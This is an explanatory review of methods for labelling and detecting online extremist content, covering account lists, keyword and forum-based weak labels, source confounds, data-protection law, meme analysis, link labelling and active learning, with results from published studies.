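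Lists from less careful sources can be much worse. Fernandez, Asif and Alani (2018), in *Online Radicalisation*, cite a BBC report that a list of supposed ISIS accounts from the hacker collective Anonymous included Barack Obama and BBC News. At least one research team used 76,000 tweets from accounts that Anonymous had identified as pro-ISIS, though those accounts may not have come from the same list.

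Following an extremist is weaker evidence that an account is extremist than being on a checked list. Berger and Strathearn (2013) collected 3,542 accounts by starting from the followers of 12 white nationalists on Twitter, and only 44% of the accounts overtly identified as white nationalist. Some of the others may have hidden their views, but researchers, reporters and opponents also follow extremists.

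Accounts are easier for people to check than isolated posts because they have a profile and a history. Fernandez and Alani's *Artificial Intelligence and Online Extremism* describes a project by Berger and a colleague in which people labelled about 7,600 accounts as ISIS supporters or not. A classifier trained on 6,000 of them correctly classified 94% of the rest, mainly by using profile descriptions, but about 30% of accounts had no usable profile information.

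Even when an account is correctly labelled extremist, the label also covers its posts about unrelated subjects. Using lists of organisations avoids some of these errors because official accounts post mostly about their cause. But the lists omit new groups, groups that nobody has banned, and the many extremists who belong to no organisation.

### Keyword matches

A keyword search can cover a whole platform and find extremists whom nobody has listed. But it misses any post that doesn't contain the chosen words, including posts in other languages and most posts that use new code words. Ferrara notes that researchers who start from religious terms collect many posts with no connection to extremism, and that watch lists of names and events bring in tweets that only link to the news.

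Some published labelling rules look doubtful even before anyone checks the posts. Fernandez and Alani describe a study that sorted 57,000 Twitter users into supporters and opponents of ISIS by whether they wrote the group's name in full or abbreviated it. That rule could classify a newspaper as a supporter or opponent because of its house style. Another study used hashtags including #Islamophobia to collect training tweets about hate and extremism, but people often use that hashtag to complain about hostility to Muslims.

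Rowe and Saif, in *Mining Pro-ISIS Radicalisation Signals from Social Media Users*, counted a user as showing pro-ISIS behaviour if they adopted pro-ISIS terms or shared material from pro-ISIS accounts. This rule identified 727 accounts. Saif later used 566 of them as the positive examples for a new classifier, so any mistakes in those labels carried over into the second study.

Fernandez and Alani found three recurring kinds of false positive in datasets labelled by vocabulary or sharing. The first was news, such as "Islamic State hacks Swedish radio station". The second was ordinary religious advice, such as a tweet recommending prayer and the Qur'an. The third was counter-speech, including a tweet that rejected armed jihad as a way to establish a caliphate. That tweet contains "jihad" and "Khilafah", which a keyword list for ISIS might well include.

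Like vocabulary, sharing is not proof of support, because people who share a magazine don't necessarily sympathise with it. *Who Disseminates Rumiyah?* (2018) compares the influence of sympathisers and non-sympathisers who spread Rumiyah, an ISIS magazine, on Twitter. Links and images need their own labelling rules.

Nobody seems to have measured the overall share of false positives in these datasets. Most researchers checked only some of the labels or none. They often used students or crowd workers for the checks, and they rarely published the data. Fernandez and Alani quote a critique of the field, *Studying Jihadists on Social Media*, which concluded that "nobody knows how many irrelevant accounts are present in past studies". When Fernandez and colleagues asked crowd workers to relabel tweets, people from different parts of the world judged radicalisation differently. Only 12% of the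 annotators came from the Middle East.

Keywords work better as a first step before reading. Rekik, Ameur and colleagues, in *Building an Arabic Social Corpus for Dangerous Profile Extraction on Social Networks*, searched for an expert's keywords and for posts from a week before to a month after known attacks. They removed media accounts, which should have eliminated many news reports, and then had a sociologist read the remaining profiles. But the sociologist's rules put people who had left a terrorist group in the same "terrorist" class as its leaders, even if they expressed regret, and expert reading could not correct that error in the codebook.

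### A classifier of white supremacist language

*A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language* (Yoder, Diab and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough public attempt to make forum and account labels work. It uses weak labels partly because annotators struggle to recognise white supremacism in short posts. In one earlier dataset of tweets, agreement between annotators (kappa) was only 0.11.

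One collection combined 4.3 million posts from nine sources. About three-quarters came from 4chan, including posts by users who had chosen a Nazi, fascist, Confederate or white supremacist flag to appear beside their messages. Other posts came from Stormfront, the neo-Nazi forum Iron March, leaked chats of the group Patriot Front, and tweets by organisations that the Southern Poverty Law Center lists as hate groups. The collection also included news articles, books and manifestos.

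Yoder and colleagues then filtered the collection. They excluded some off-topic sections of Stormfront and removed every post of ten words or fewer, because short posts often make no sense without context. They ran LDA with 30 topics, and one researcher read 20 posts from each topic, scoring each post 1 if it expressed a white supremacist belief, 0 if it was neutral or unclear, and −1 if it was not white supremacist. Most topics had a negative average score. They kept the six topics with the highest averages, which concerned antisemitism, anti-Black racism, European politics and Nazism. After sampling, they had 118,842 posts, all labelled "white supremacist".

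Many of these labels must have been wrong. The best topic had an average of 0.55, so between 55% and 78% of the posts read were white supremacist. The sixth topic had an average of 0.15, so the share was between 15% and 58%. Choosing six topics also removed any coded posts about other subjects, and the minimum length removed short slogans.

The negative examples came from two collections. The first contained 159,019 neutral posts, matched as closely as possible to the white supremacist posts by type of source, subject and year. For forum posts, the researchers used Reddit's r/politics and r/Europe. For tweets, they searched for non-derogatory words common in the white supremacist tweets. They matched articles with American news, and white supremacist Discord chats with ordinary ones. The neutral labels were probably more accurate than the positive ones, because if 0.1% of the neutral posts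 were extremist, only about 160 would be mislabelled.

The second collection contained 87,807 posts from anti-racist Reddit forums, organisations and blogs. Hate-speech classifiers often label any mention of a minority as hateful, because such mentions are common in the hateful posts they are trained on. Anti-racist posts also often mention minorities and white supremacy, so using them as negative examples can train a classifier to rely on more than those words.

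### How well it generalised

The table shows the classifier's ROC AUC scores on four human-labelled datasets that were not used in training. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen white supremacist text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text of the other class. Guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. The percentages in the headings are the shares of white supremacist texts.

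| Labels used in training | Tweets (55%) | 4chan, 8chan and r/The_Donald (7.1%) | Tweets (1.8%) | Offline propaganda (92%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels only | 55.2 | 82.0 | 84.7 | 68.5 |
| Weak labels only | 71.0 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 85.1 |
| Both | 70.0 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 89.2 |

Training on weak labels gave better results than training on the combined hand labels on all four datasets, and training on both was best on three. The advantage on offline propaganda is less certain, because an older classifier trained on a single set of hand-labelled tweets scored 89.1 there. Yoder and colleagues also kept six topics because that number gave the best results on their evaluation datasets, so the scores are probably a little too high. ROC AUC does not show how many posts are wrongly flagged when extremist posts are rare, and the researchers acknowledge that precision was especially weak on the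 two datasets with few positives.

A test of the effect of anti-racist posts used 762 artificial sentences that mention minorities without expressing hate, including some that quote hate speech to oppose it. The classifier labelled 60.5% of these sentences correctly when its negative examples were all neutral posts. Using a similar number of negative examples that included anti-racist posts raised this to 69.2%, but lowered the average ROC AUC on the four other datasets from 84.3 to 82.8.

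That seems a good trade-off for a classifier that might be used to remove posts, since it labelled about 66 fewer harmless sentences white supremacist. But even with the anti-racist examples, the classifier got about 235 of the 762 wrong.

### Learning the forum instead of the ideology

When the source determines the label, a classifier can succeed by recognising the source, a problem known as the source confound. For example, 4chan users often call one another "anon", and Reddit users talk about "upvotes". If every 4chan post in the training set is positive and every Reddit post is negative, these words predict the label very well, so the classifier tends to learn them even though neither has anything to do with white supremacy.

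Testing a classifier on posts held out from the same collection, as is usual, would not expose this problem, because those posts would contain the same clues. A classifier that had learned only to tell 4chan from Reddit could score almost 100% on them, but on a new platform it might do no better than guessing.

Matched negatives remove some of the clues a classifier can use to separate the classes. If both classes discuss immigration in 2017, neither the subject nor the year predicts the label, so the classifier has to find another difference. Hemphill compared Stormfront and alt-right Twitter accounts with popular posts from all of Reddit, without such matching. Some of the differences in that comparison, such as how often people mention films and games, may reflect what each site is for.

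But posts matched by subject and year still come from different sites. In the dataset of Yoder and colleagues, 100,000 of the 118,842 positive examples are forum posts, and their matched negatives come from Reddit, which supplied none of those positives. The site therefore still reveals the label for about 84% of the positive examples. The tweets and Discord chats are better matched because both classes come from the same service, though the accounts still differ.

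Yoder and colleagues recognised the problem and tested the classifier on datasets in which people had labelled posts of both classes from the same sites. The score of 87.8 on posts from 4chan, 8chan and r/The_Donald is good evidence that the classifier learned more than the difference between 4chan and Reddit. It isn't conclusive, because recognising 4chan would still have raised the score if white supremacist posts were more common there than on r/The_Donald.

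The best remedy is to include both extremist and harmless posts from each source. A team could read posts from Stormfront's computer section and keep the harmless ones as negative examples, then search Reddit for extremist posts to use as positive ones. This requires some hand labelling, but even a few hundred such posts would be direct counterexamples to the rule that the forum determines the label.

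The confound also matters if a team uses the classifier to compare platforms. *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?* (2026), a study of opinions about government policy, rescored the same posts with a different classifier and got different shares of positive and negative opinion. A classifier that partly detects whether a post comes from 4chan could likewise label more 4chan posts as extremist than human readers would.

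### Later uses of forum posts

Researchers still use forums as a source of extremist text. In *Unifying the Extremes*, Lahnala, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025) treated posts from Stormfront and from incel communities on Reddit, along with quotations from ISIS magazines, as "known extremist discourse". They removed posts of fewer than ten words but kept general sections of Stormfront such as "Lounge". They compared each post with 89 statements from psychological questionnaires about topics such as authoritarianism and violent intentions, and reduced the results to 11 traits. They did not use the source of a post as a training label.

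These traits helped predict which Reddit users would later join an incel community. ROC AUC rose from just over 60 at ten months before joining to about 90 at three to four months before. Joining a forum is recorded, so nobody had to judge individual posts for the test. But the test measured who joins a community, and a user can join without writing anything extremist.

*IYKYK* describes what is probably the best way for a team with few labels to use forum posts. The researchers first trained a language model to predict missing words in about nine million posts each from Stormfront and an incel forum. The model learned the forums' vocabulary without any label marking the posts as extremist. They then trained it on the English posts in COUNTER, the hand-labelled dataset of Riabi and colleagues. The table gives macro-F1 for the dataset's two scales.

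| Extra posts read before training | Calls to action | Radicalisation level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 56.4 |
| Incel forum | 68.1 | 59.6 |
| Stormfront | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| Both | 66.7 | 60.0 |

Most versions improved by two to four points, and some improved further when the model also learned a related task, such as identifying the ideology. Incel posts helped at least as much as Stormfront posts, even though COUNTER mainly covers far-right and jihadist content, so the model may have learned more about hostile, informal writing in general than about a particular ideology. The gains were smaller in French, as expected, since the forums are mostly in English.

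This approach largely avoids the source confound because the forum never serves as a label. It makes a small labelled dataset more useful, but still needs one for the final training, about 1,850 hand-labelled posts in this case.

### Legal limits on collecting, keeping and sharing posts

The law may restrict a team from copying a post into a dataset even if anyone can read the post. Bennett Moses (2021), in *Tracking Violent Extremism Online and the Challenge of Open-Source Intelligence*, identifies three areas of law that apply: contract law (because users accept a platform's terms), privacy and data protection law, and copyright law. Criminal law can also apply to some terrorist material.

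Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a similar UK law give extra protection to data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs. A label such as "jihadist" attached to a username probably does this. An organisation needs a specific exception to process such data. One exception covers scientific research with suitable safeguards, and another covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. A company building a moderation tool may not qualify for the research exception.

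Copyright permissions and platform access also depend on who is collecting the data. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy material for automated analysis if they have lawful access to it. Others may do the same unless the copyright owner has reserved the right. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to certain data for studying risks such as the spread of illegal content, but a commercial team generally wouldn't qualify.

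In the UK, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence, without a reasonable excuse, to collect or possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, or to view it online. Since 2019 the Act has expressly recognised academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. Most extremist posts contain no such information, but a large download from a forum could include a bomb-making manual. Before collecting data, a team should get legal advice and decide what to do with such a file. ISD's *Researching the Evolving Online Ecosystem Annex* (2022) recommends security measures to protect researchers who collect data from violent extremists.

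Sharing a dataset of extremist posts is also risky, because it could help someone train a program to write more of them. Somebody has already built such a bot from 4chan posts. Yoder and colleagues therefore planned to release their dataset only to people they had vetted. They also removed common first names from the chats and paraphrased the posts they quoted. *IYKYK* restricts its data to verified researchers who sign an agreement on responsible use. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder for outsiders to find wrong labels.

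Researchers have often shared only the identification numbers of tweets, so others must download the text from Twitter. This respects deletions, but the dataset shrinks over time. In 2022, Yoder and colleagues recovered 44.9% of the tweets in one older collection and 36.8% in another. The missing tweets are probably not a random selection, because moderators remove the most blatant posts and suspend the most active extremists. A team that rebuilds an old dataset this way may therefore get milder examples than the original researchers had, with labels based on rules it can no longer check.

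## Memes and linked websites as evidence for a label

An annotator who reads only a post's words can miss its meaning if the post also contains a picture or a link. *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (Botelho, Vidgen and Hale, 2021) gives the example of a photograph of Muslims at prayer with the words "Woken up yet?" Neither is hateful alone, but together they present ordinary worshippers as a threat.

Botelho and colleagues asked trained annotators to label 5,000 tweets that each contained text and an image, and to record whether the text, the image or both had informed the label. For the 2,329 tweets that were hateful, opposed hate or reclaimed a slur, annotators relied on both in 61.4% of cases, on the text alone in 37.5% and on the image alone in 1.1%. The researchers had found half of the 5,000 tweets by searching for keywords, so the image-only figure is probably too low.

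A linked page can matter as much to a post's label as a meme does. "Worth ten minutes of your time" could introduce a recipe or a manifesto, so an annotator has to look at the page before labelling the post.

### The parts of a meme

A meme is an image that people copy and alter, often as a joke. Annotators can label the picture, the text overlaid on it, the caption posted with the meme, and the template, which is the image or layout that people reuse with new content.

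The same template can be harmless or extremist. In 2016 and 2017, people online often used a sad version of the cartoon character Pepe the Frog to express disappointment. But Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018), in *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, found versions from those years in which the frog wears a Nazi officer's cap in front of the gates of Auschwitz. The ADL treats Pepe as a hate symbol, but a team that labelled every picture of the frog extremist would mislabel many jokes. Some templates are stronger evidence, such as the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature of a Jewish man. The drawing itself is hateful, though a critic may reproduce it to condemn it.

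A meme's caption can also change its meaning. Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, show a meme that most datasets would label normal, but they label it hateful because the accompanying post turns it into an attack on people's health.

Most meme datasets have a single label for hate or harm, which doesn't fit extremism very well. The guidelines in *ArPoMeme* (2026), a dataset of Arabic political memes, fit it better. Annotators look at text and image together and answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the meme sets two groups against each other, whether it humiliates or dehumanises one of them, and whether it explicitly calls for action against a group. Visual evidence includes opposing flags, people drawn as rats, and raised fists. A boycott counts as action, so a "yes" to the third question doesn't by itself make a meme extremist.

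### Extracting text and matching images

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the words in a picture into text that a program can search. Xing and colleagues ran it on memes from X, 4chan and the Chinese platform Weibo, and discarded images with no readable text. This removed any image that relied on a symbol alone. They had also set the OCR software to recognise English, so it may have missed some of the Chinese text.

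OCR errors can create false positives too. Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) found in *FBHM* that unusual lettering was the most common cause of harmless memes being flagged as hateful. The programs failed to read the friendly wording but still read the name of a minority. In a seed set of a few hundred memes, a person can correct the extracted text by hand.

Perceptual hashing finds near-identical images. The usual method shrinks an image and breaks it into patterns of light and dark, from broad areas to fine detail. It keeps 64 values for the broadest patterns and turns each into a 1 or a 0, which gives the image a 64-digit code. The distance between two images is the number of positions at which their codes differ. Resizing a picture or adding a small logo should change only a few positions, while unrelated pictures usually differ in about half.

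Hashing saves annotators from labelling the same picture repeatedly. When two posts contain near-identical pictures, a team should copy only the picture's label, not the post's, because the captions may differ. All copies of a picture should also go into the same set, either training or test. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) reports that a widely used dataset of memes about US politics had many duplicates across its training and test sets, which led to inaccurate evaluations.

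Joint image-text embeddings can recognise that two different photographs show the same thing, which hashing can't do. A model such as CLIP learns from millions of captioned pictures to place each picture's embedding close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. A team can then search a collection of images with a written description such as "a crowd with torches".

These embeddings capture what a picture shows much better than what the person posting it means. Smirnova and Makhortykh (2026) collected 404,013 images from 31 Russian far-right Telegram channels for *Strong men create good memes*. They used face recognition to find pictures of five politicians, then clustered the CLIP embeddings for each politician. Some clusters contained one template with different captions, but others shared only a motif, such as men in suits. One of the researchers viewed every image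 in each cluster before assigning it to a political narrative. Automatic captions were little help with irony, and the captions for pictures of Putin and Zelensky shared many keywords even though the channels portrayed the two men very differently.

### Naming memes from a human-written catalogue

Zannettou and colleagues carried out the best-known large study of memes from fringe communities. They collected 160 million images posted between July 2016 and July 2017 on Twitter, Reddit, Gab and 4chan's politics board, /pol/. The method had four main steps:

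1. Calculate a perceptual hash for every image.
2. Cluster the images from /pol/, Gab and the Reddit forum r/The_Donald, using a density method that links images at a distance of 8 or less.
3. Compare the most central image in each cluster with the galleries of Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes written by volunteers, and name the cluster after the best match.
4. Search for further copies on Twitter and the rest of Reddit.

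A cluster can contain images further apart than the limit, because the method links them through intermediate images. The researchers print the codes of three frog images from one cluster. The first two differ in 6 positions, but the third differs from each of them in 12.

Between 63% and 69% of the images on each fringe site did not fit into any cluster. The catalogue supplied names for 24% of the clusters from /pol/, 15% from Gab and 13% from r/The_Donald. Three of the researchers checked 200 named clusters and judged 89% of the names correct.

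That is good accuracy for recognising a meme, but the names aren't labels for extremism. "Pepe the Frog" covers both the jokes and the Nazi versions, and the researchers left the overlaid text for future work. A catalogue also omits templates that nobody has documented yet. For a first dataset, it is mainly useful for suggesting which groups of images to review and giving annotators background on unfamiliar pictures.

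### The Hateful Memes benchmark

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, built a test that programs could not pass by looking at only the text or only the picture. In their example, the sentence "love the way you smell today" appears over a picture of a skunk. Replacing the skunk with roses turns the meme into a compliment, and changing the words to "skunks have a very particular smell" turns it into a plain fact. For each hateful meme, annotators tried to create harmless versions like these, called benign confounders, by changing the picture or the text just enough.

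The Facebook researchers started with more than a million images from public groups. They rebuilt suitable memes with licensed stock photographs, had people rate how hateful they were, and added the confounders. The final dataset had 10,000 memes, which took annotators an average of 27 minutes each, or about 4,500 hours in total.

Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 84.7% of the time. The best program using both image and text reached 69.5%, compared with 62.8% for a text-only program and about 53% for the best image-only one.

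The benchmark is less useful as training data for extremism because it lacks much of the most clearly extremist material. Annotators removed memes with slurs, calls to violence or invitations to acts of terrorism before the rebuilding began.

Confounders also show the limits of joint embeddings. *GatedCLIP* (Guo, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) reports a ROC AUC of 0.49 for plain CLIP embeddings on this dataset, no better than guessing. Training a small additional network raised the score to 0.66, still below the 0.69 that Kiela and colleagues reported for text alone in 2020.

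### Results from 2026

Newer models do better on the older Hateful Memes benchmark, but the improvement doesn't always carry over to other memes. Bhaskar and colleagues made 500 memes using 25 techniques, including sarcasm, visual metaphor and counter-speech, with ten versions of each meme that differ only in the group they mention. A version of Qwen3-VL trained on Hateful Memes had a macro-F1 of 74.1 on that benchmark and 45.5 on the new memes. GPT-5 mini, without special training, fell from 73.6 to 50.2. Two-thirds of the new memes are hateful, so flipping a coin would score about 49.

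All the models tended to flag counter-speech because it contained hostile words next to a group's name. Text classifiers make the same mistake, and adding the picture did not correct it.

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested how much a small labelled set helps. They used 500 examples made from 50 of the original memes, and kept all versions of those memes out of the test. Ordinary further training barely changed the scores. A method that leaves the model itself unchanged but learns a small adjustment to its internal activity at each layer raised Qwen3-VL's score from 46.0 to 72.8. This is encouraging for a team with few labels, but the same four experts made the training and test memes, and real memes would vary more.

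Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, labelled the text, the image and the combination of the two separately as hateful or not for 5,569 posts. They sorted the eight possible patterns of labels into three levels of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of posts for which each model correctly classified the combination. In the last row, copies of a model generate arguments for and against a hateful reading before GPT-5 classifies the post.

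| Model | Hateful if either part is | One hateful part, harmless whole | Harmless parts, hateful whole, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 39.5 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1 | 61.3 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.6 | 50.7 | 24.8 |
| GPT-5 after a debate | 92.6 | 87.2 | 69.1 |

The middle column matters most for counter-speech. GPT-5 on its own wrongly flagged about half of the posts in which one part looked hateful but the other made the whole harmless. The right-hand column may overstate how well Gemini 2.5 Pro performs, because the researchers used it and another model to write captions for many of the difficult posts.

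*Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested more recent models on 354 memes, mostly about COVID-19. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 78.8% of them correctly, GPT-5.5 69.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4% and Kimi K2.6 61.8%. A much smaller model trained on labelled memes from the same dataset reached 88.0%. Some of this gap probably comes from the instructions given to the larger models, which described a harmful meme only as one that "causes harm or has the potential to cause harm". The smaller model was trained on thousands of examples that showed what the annotators meant by that.

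More context does not always help models classify memes. When Xing and colleagues gave eight models the accompanying post as well as the meme, six became worse at identifying the kind of hate. Results were mixed on the simpler task of telling hateful memes from normal ones. Gemini 3's F1 rose from 57.6 to 70.8, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell from 91.0 to 87.5. Qwen's high scores are suspect because it was one of three models that proposed labels for the dataset.

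None of these benchmarks specifically tests extremism, but they suggest that a team should check any model on memes from its own data, including some that oppose extremism, before relying on the model's labels.

### Labelling a post by its link

The simplest way to use links is to list extremist websites and give a weak label to every post that links to one of them. In a more careful version, someone reads and labels the linked page, and that label is used as one piece of evidence about the post.

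Labelling linked content can save a lot of work because people share the same links repeatedly. ISD's *Quantifying Extremism*, a study of far-right Telegram channels connected with riots in the UK, found 459 YouTube links that users had shared more than 6,000 times in total. Labelling those 459 videos would provide evidence about thousands of posts.

A list of websites alone, however, may match very few links. *Domain-Level Detection and Disruption of Disinformation* (2022) started with a pro-Russian Telegram channel and followed forwarded messages to others. Of about a million messages, 147,584 contained a link to a website, but only 834 of these (0.6%) matched the researchers' list of disinformation sites. They could extend the list by checking what else the channels linked to. In one channel, 1,000 recent posts yielded 61 new domains. Somebody still has to examine each new site, because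 extremists also link to ordinary ones.

The match rate is low because extremist channels often link to mainstream sites. ISD's *Telegram as a Buttress* (2022) collected 659,110 messages from 238 German-language far-right and conspiracy channels between January and September 2021. The messages contained 371,988 links to 8,252 domains, and only 8% of the links led to alternative platforms that the channels had shared more than 15 times. A companion study, *Detours and Diversions* (2022), found that about half the links that far-right users posted on established platforms led to other established platforms. Heyn and Whittaker followed links over a longer period, in 785,865 messages from 86 German extremist channels between 2020 and 2022.

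A link to a reputable website doesn't make a post harmless. *Recontextualized Knowledge and Narrative Coalitions on Telegram* (2024) examined 24,198 channels, found by starting from right-wing extremist ones. Many of the links in these channels led to scholarly work. A post can cite a real study of crime statistics to support a call for mass expulsion.

### Five difficult cases

Suppose a team has correctly listed a neo-Nazi group's website as extremist, and a journalist reporting on the group posts a link to its manifesto on that site. A rule that labels posts by the websites they link to would mark the journalist's post extremist, although only the linked page is extremist. The page should keep its label, but somebody should read the post before labelling it.

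A critic who links to the manifesto and calls it poisonous causes the same error. Removing known news accounts from the data would prevent many of the errors caused by journalists' posts but few of those caused by critics' posts, because critics are often private individuals. Posts by both groups are valuable negative examples.

A shortened address, such as one from bit.ly, hides the destination, so the rule finds no match. A program can follow the redirect and record the final address. *Topic-wise Exploration of the Telegram Group-verse* (2024) did this for bit.ly links in a broad collection of Telegram groups. Of these links, 4.2% led to popular domains, 67.4% to less common websites and 28.4% to expired domains. Expanding the addresses is therefore worthwhile, but most will lead to sites that nobody has put on a list.

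If a linked page is dead, the team can look for an archived copy from around the date of the post. If there isn't one, the team should label the link "unknown" rather than "harmless". A working page can also mislead, because someone may have bought the domain after it expired and put a casino site there. Teams should save a copy of each linked page when they collect the post, and record the date.

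The hardest case is a site that hosts all kinds of content, such as YouTube. Listing the whole domain would label cookery videos extremist, and leaving it out would miss much of what extremists share. *TeraGram* (2026), a large Telegram dataset, excludes such platforms, including Gab, BitChute and 4chan as well as YouTube and Facebook, from its classification of websites.

*The Conspiracy Money Machine* (2023) improves on this by listing individual channels, videos and forums. The researchers found that 11,487 Telegram channels had posted 465,744 links to known conspiracy material. Of these links, 297,170 matched a list of websites. The other 36% led to specific pages on platforms such as YouTube and Reddit. A list of domains would have either missed these links or labelled everything else on those platforms as conspiracy material too. The more detailed list takes more work to maintain, but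 is probably worth it for extremist content.

### When text, image and link disagree

Suppose somebody posts "Good to see these going up outside the school at last". On its own, the sentence could be about road signs. But the attached photograph shows a neo-Nazi group's recruitment poster on a lamp post, and the link leads to a local newspaper's report on the police investigation. Together, the text, photograph and link express approval of the poster, so the post supports the group.

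Suppose a parent posts the same photograph and link with the words "Who let these go up outside a school?" This sentence is also harmless on its own, but the parent objects to the poster.

| What the annotator records | First post | Second post |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Not extremist | Not extremist |
| Image, including the words on the poster | Extremist | Extremist |
| Linked page | Not extremist (news) | Not extremist (news) |
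| Attitude to the poster | Supports | Opposes |
| Whole post | Extremist | Not extremist (counter-speech) |
| Parts that decided the label | Text and image | Text and image |

The three parts have the same labels in both posts, but the posts as a whole have opposite labels, so no rule for combining the part labels can get both right. A majority vote would miss the first post, and a rule that flags any post with an extremist part would wrongly flag the second. The posts' labels differ because of each author's attitude to the image, so somebody has to label the whole post separately.

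Annotators should label a post's text and picture separately, each without having seen the other, so that their opinion of one doesn't influence their label for the other. They can then open the saved copy of the linked page and judge the whole post. This process takes several times as long as giving each post a single label, so a small team could label every post as a whole and label the parts only for extremist posts and harmless ones that look similar.

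The dataset should also keep the original image, its hash, the corrected overlaid text, the template's name if there is one, and the full web address. Xing and colleagues discarded web addresses as noise, which makes sense for studying memes but removes the evidence needed for link labels.

Separate labels matter most in training. A text-only classifier trained on whole-post labels will learn that "Good to see these going up outside the school at last" is extremist, and may later flag a post about road signs. Such a classifier should learn from the text labels, while one that also processes images can learn from the whole-post labels. If the label came from a link, the team should remove the address from the training text, or the classifier may memorise the list of websites.

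## Choosing which posts to label next

Word lists, borrowed labels, clusters and links can all suggest posts worth reading, but they usually suggest far more than a team can afford to label. Active learning is a way of choosing among them. People label posts in rounds, and the classifier trained on the labels so far helps to select the next batch:

1. Label a seed set that contains some extremist posts.
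2. Train a classifier on it.
3. Use the classifier to select a batch of unlabelled posts, typically 50 to 100.
4. Have annotators label the batch, and add it to the training set.
5. Retrain the classifier and repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

A small random sample would probably contain no extremist posts, so a team has to find its first extremist examples some other way. The kinds of extremism it finds first can affect every later round of labelling.

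### Four selection rules

The classifier gives each post x a score p(x) between 0 and 1. Suppose the seed set contains neo-Nazi posts and ordinary conversation, and the classifier scores four new posts. It gives a neo-Nazi slogan 0.93, a news report about a neo-Nazi march 0.52, a jihadist post 0.04 and a cake recipe 0.01.

Uncertainty selection picks the post with the smallest value of

|p(x) − 0.5|

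which is the news report. Its label would help the classifier learn the difference between supporting a movement and reporting on it. Some researchers measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, or by the gap between the two most likely categories. Hassan and Alikhani (2023), in *D-CALM*, point out that these measures are equivalent when there are only two categories.

Most-likely-positive selection picks the post with the largest p(x), which is the slogan. This rule should find extremist posts quickly, but they will tend to resemble the ones the team already has. Neither rule would pick the jihadist post, because the classifier gives it a very low probability of being extremist.

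Diversity selection ignores the score and looks for posts that differ from the labelled ones. The best-known version, core-set selection, picks the post with the largest value of

min over labelled posts l of ‖x − l‖

which is the distance from x to the nearest labelled post. This could bring in the jihadist post, but it could just as easily bring in the recipe, or spam.

Discriminative selection trains a second classifier to tell labelled posts from unlabelled ones, and picks the post with the largest value of

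P(unlabelled | x)

A post scores highly if the labelled set contains little like it so far. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), who introduced the method in *Discriminative Active Learning*, select each batch in 10 to 20 small steps. After each step they treat the selected posts as labelled and retrain the second classifier, which makes a batch of near-copies less likely. Nobody has to label posts between steps, because the second classifier never uses the actual labels. However, it does use the main classifier's internal representation of each post, which depends on the labels so far.

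Core-set selection is designed to put a labelled post near every other post, so it picks many oddities from sparse regions of the data. Discriminative selection should, in theory, make the labelled set resemble the whole collection, with more labels where there are more posts. In Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz's tests on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, discriminative selection was about as good as the best existing methods, but no method clearly beat uncertainty selection when the batches were large. The categories in those tests were about equally common, so the results are weak evidence about rare ones.

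### Letting existing models nominate posts

Pooling lets a team find posts to label without its own seed set. Several existing models score a collection, and annotators read posts that at least one model scores highly. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, borrowed the idea from the testing of search engines. They trained five types of classifier on each of five older hate-speech datasets, for 25 models in all. They scored a large random collection of tweets, kept those that any model scored above a threshold, and labelled a random sample of them. When they labelled only the highest-scoring tweets, they found less varied hate speech.

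Of the 4,999 tweets in the final dataset, 14.1% were labelled hateful. That is almost fifty times the rate that Tonneau and colleagues measured in random tweets, but this dataset's definition of hate was broader. For instance, one example labelled hateful mocks Republicans for getting nothing done while in power. The annotators also agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.16, so the 14.1% is a rough estimate.

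About one in eight of the hateful tweets found by pooling contained no word from a large list of known hate words, so a keyword search with that list would have missed them. Pooling probably doesn't reach far beyond known vocabulary, though, because the older datasets came largely from keyword searches. A dog whistle that appears in none of those datasets is unlikely to get a high score from any of the 25 models. A team looking for extremist posts could pool models with different origins, such as Yoder and colleagues' classifier for white supremacist content, a model trained on COUNTER and a general hate-speech classifier.

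Rahman and colleagues then simulated active learning on the tweets they had already labelled. They started with five hateful and five harmless tweets and revealed one further label at a time. With half of the labels revealed, the program had found about 80% of the hateful tweets, whereas random selection would have found 50%. The gain might be larger on an ordinary collection, because hateful tweets were already common in the pooled set.

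In this simulation, labelling the tweets most likely to be hateful produced higher F1 scores than labelling those the classifier was least certain about, especially with small labelling budgets. But the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, covered the annotators' labels as well as the classifier's predictions for the remaining tweets, so every hateful tweet an annotator read counted as a success even if the classifier learned nothing from it.

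In *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that uncertainty selection did better on unseen texts. One test used film reviews in which one opinion was much rarer than the other. With a tenth of the reviews labelled, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) was 78.7% for most-likely selection, 87.7% for random selection and 89.4% for uncertainty selection. A selection rule that is good for collecting examples can therefore be poor for training a classifier.

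Using the two rules in turn may be a sensible compromise. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of comments on news about LGBTQ+ people, first selected comments that a language model confidently placed in the rarer categories. This improved the model, particularly on the rarest category, and the study then switched to comments the model was uncertain about.

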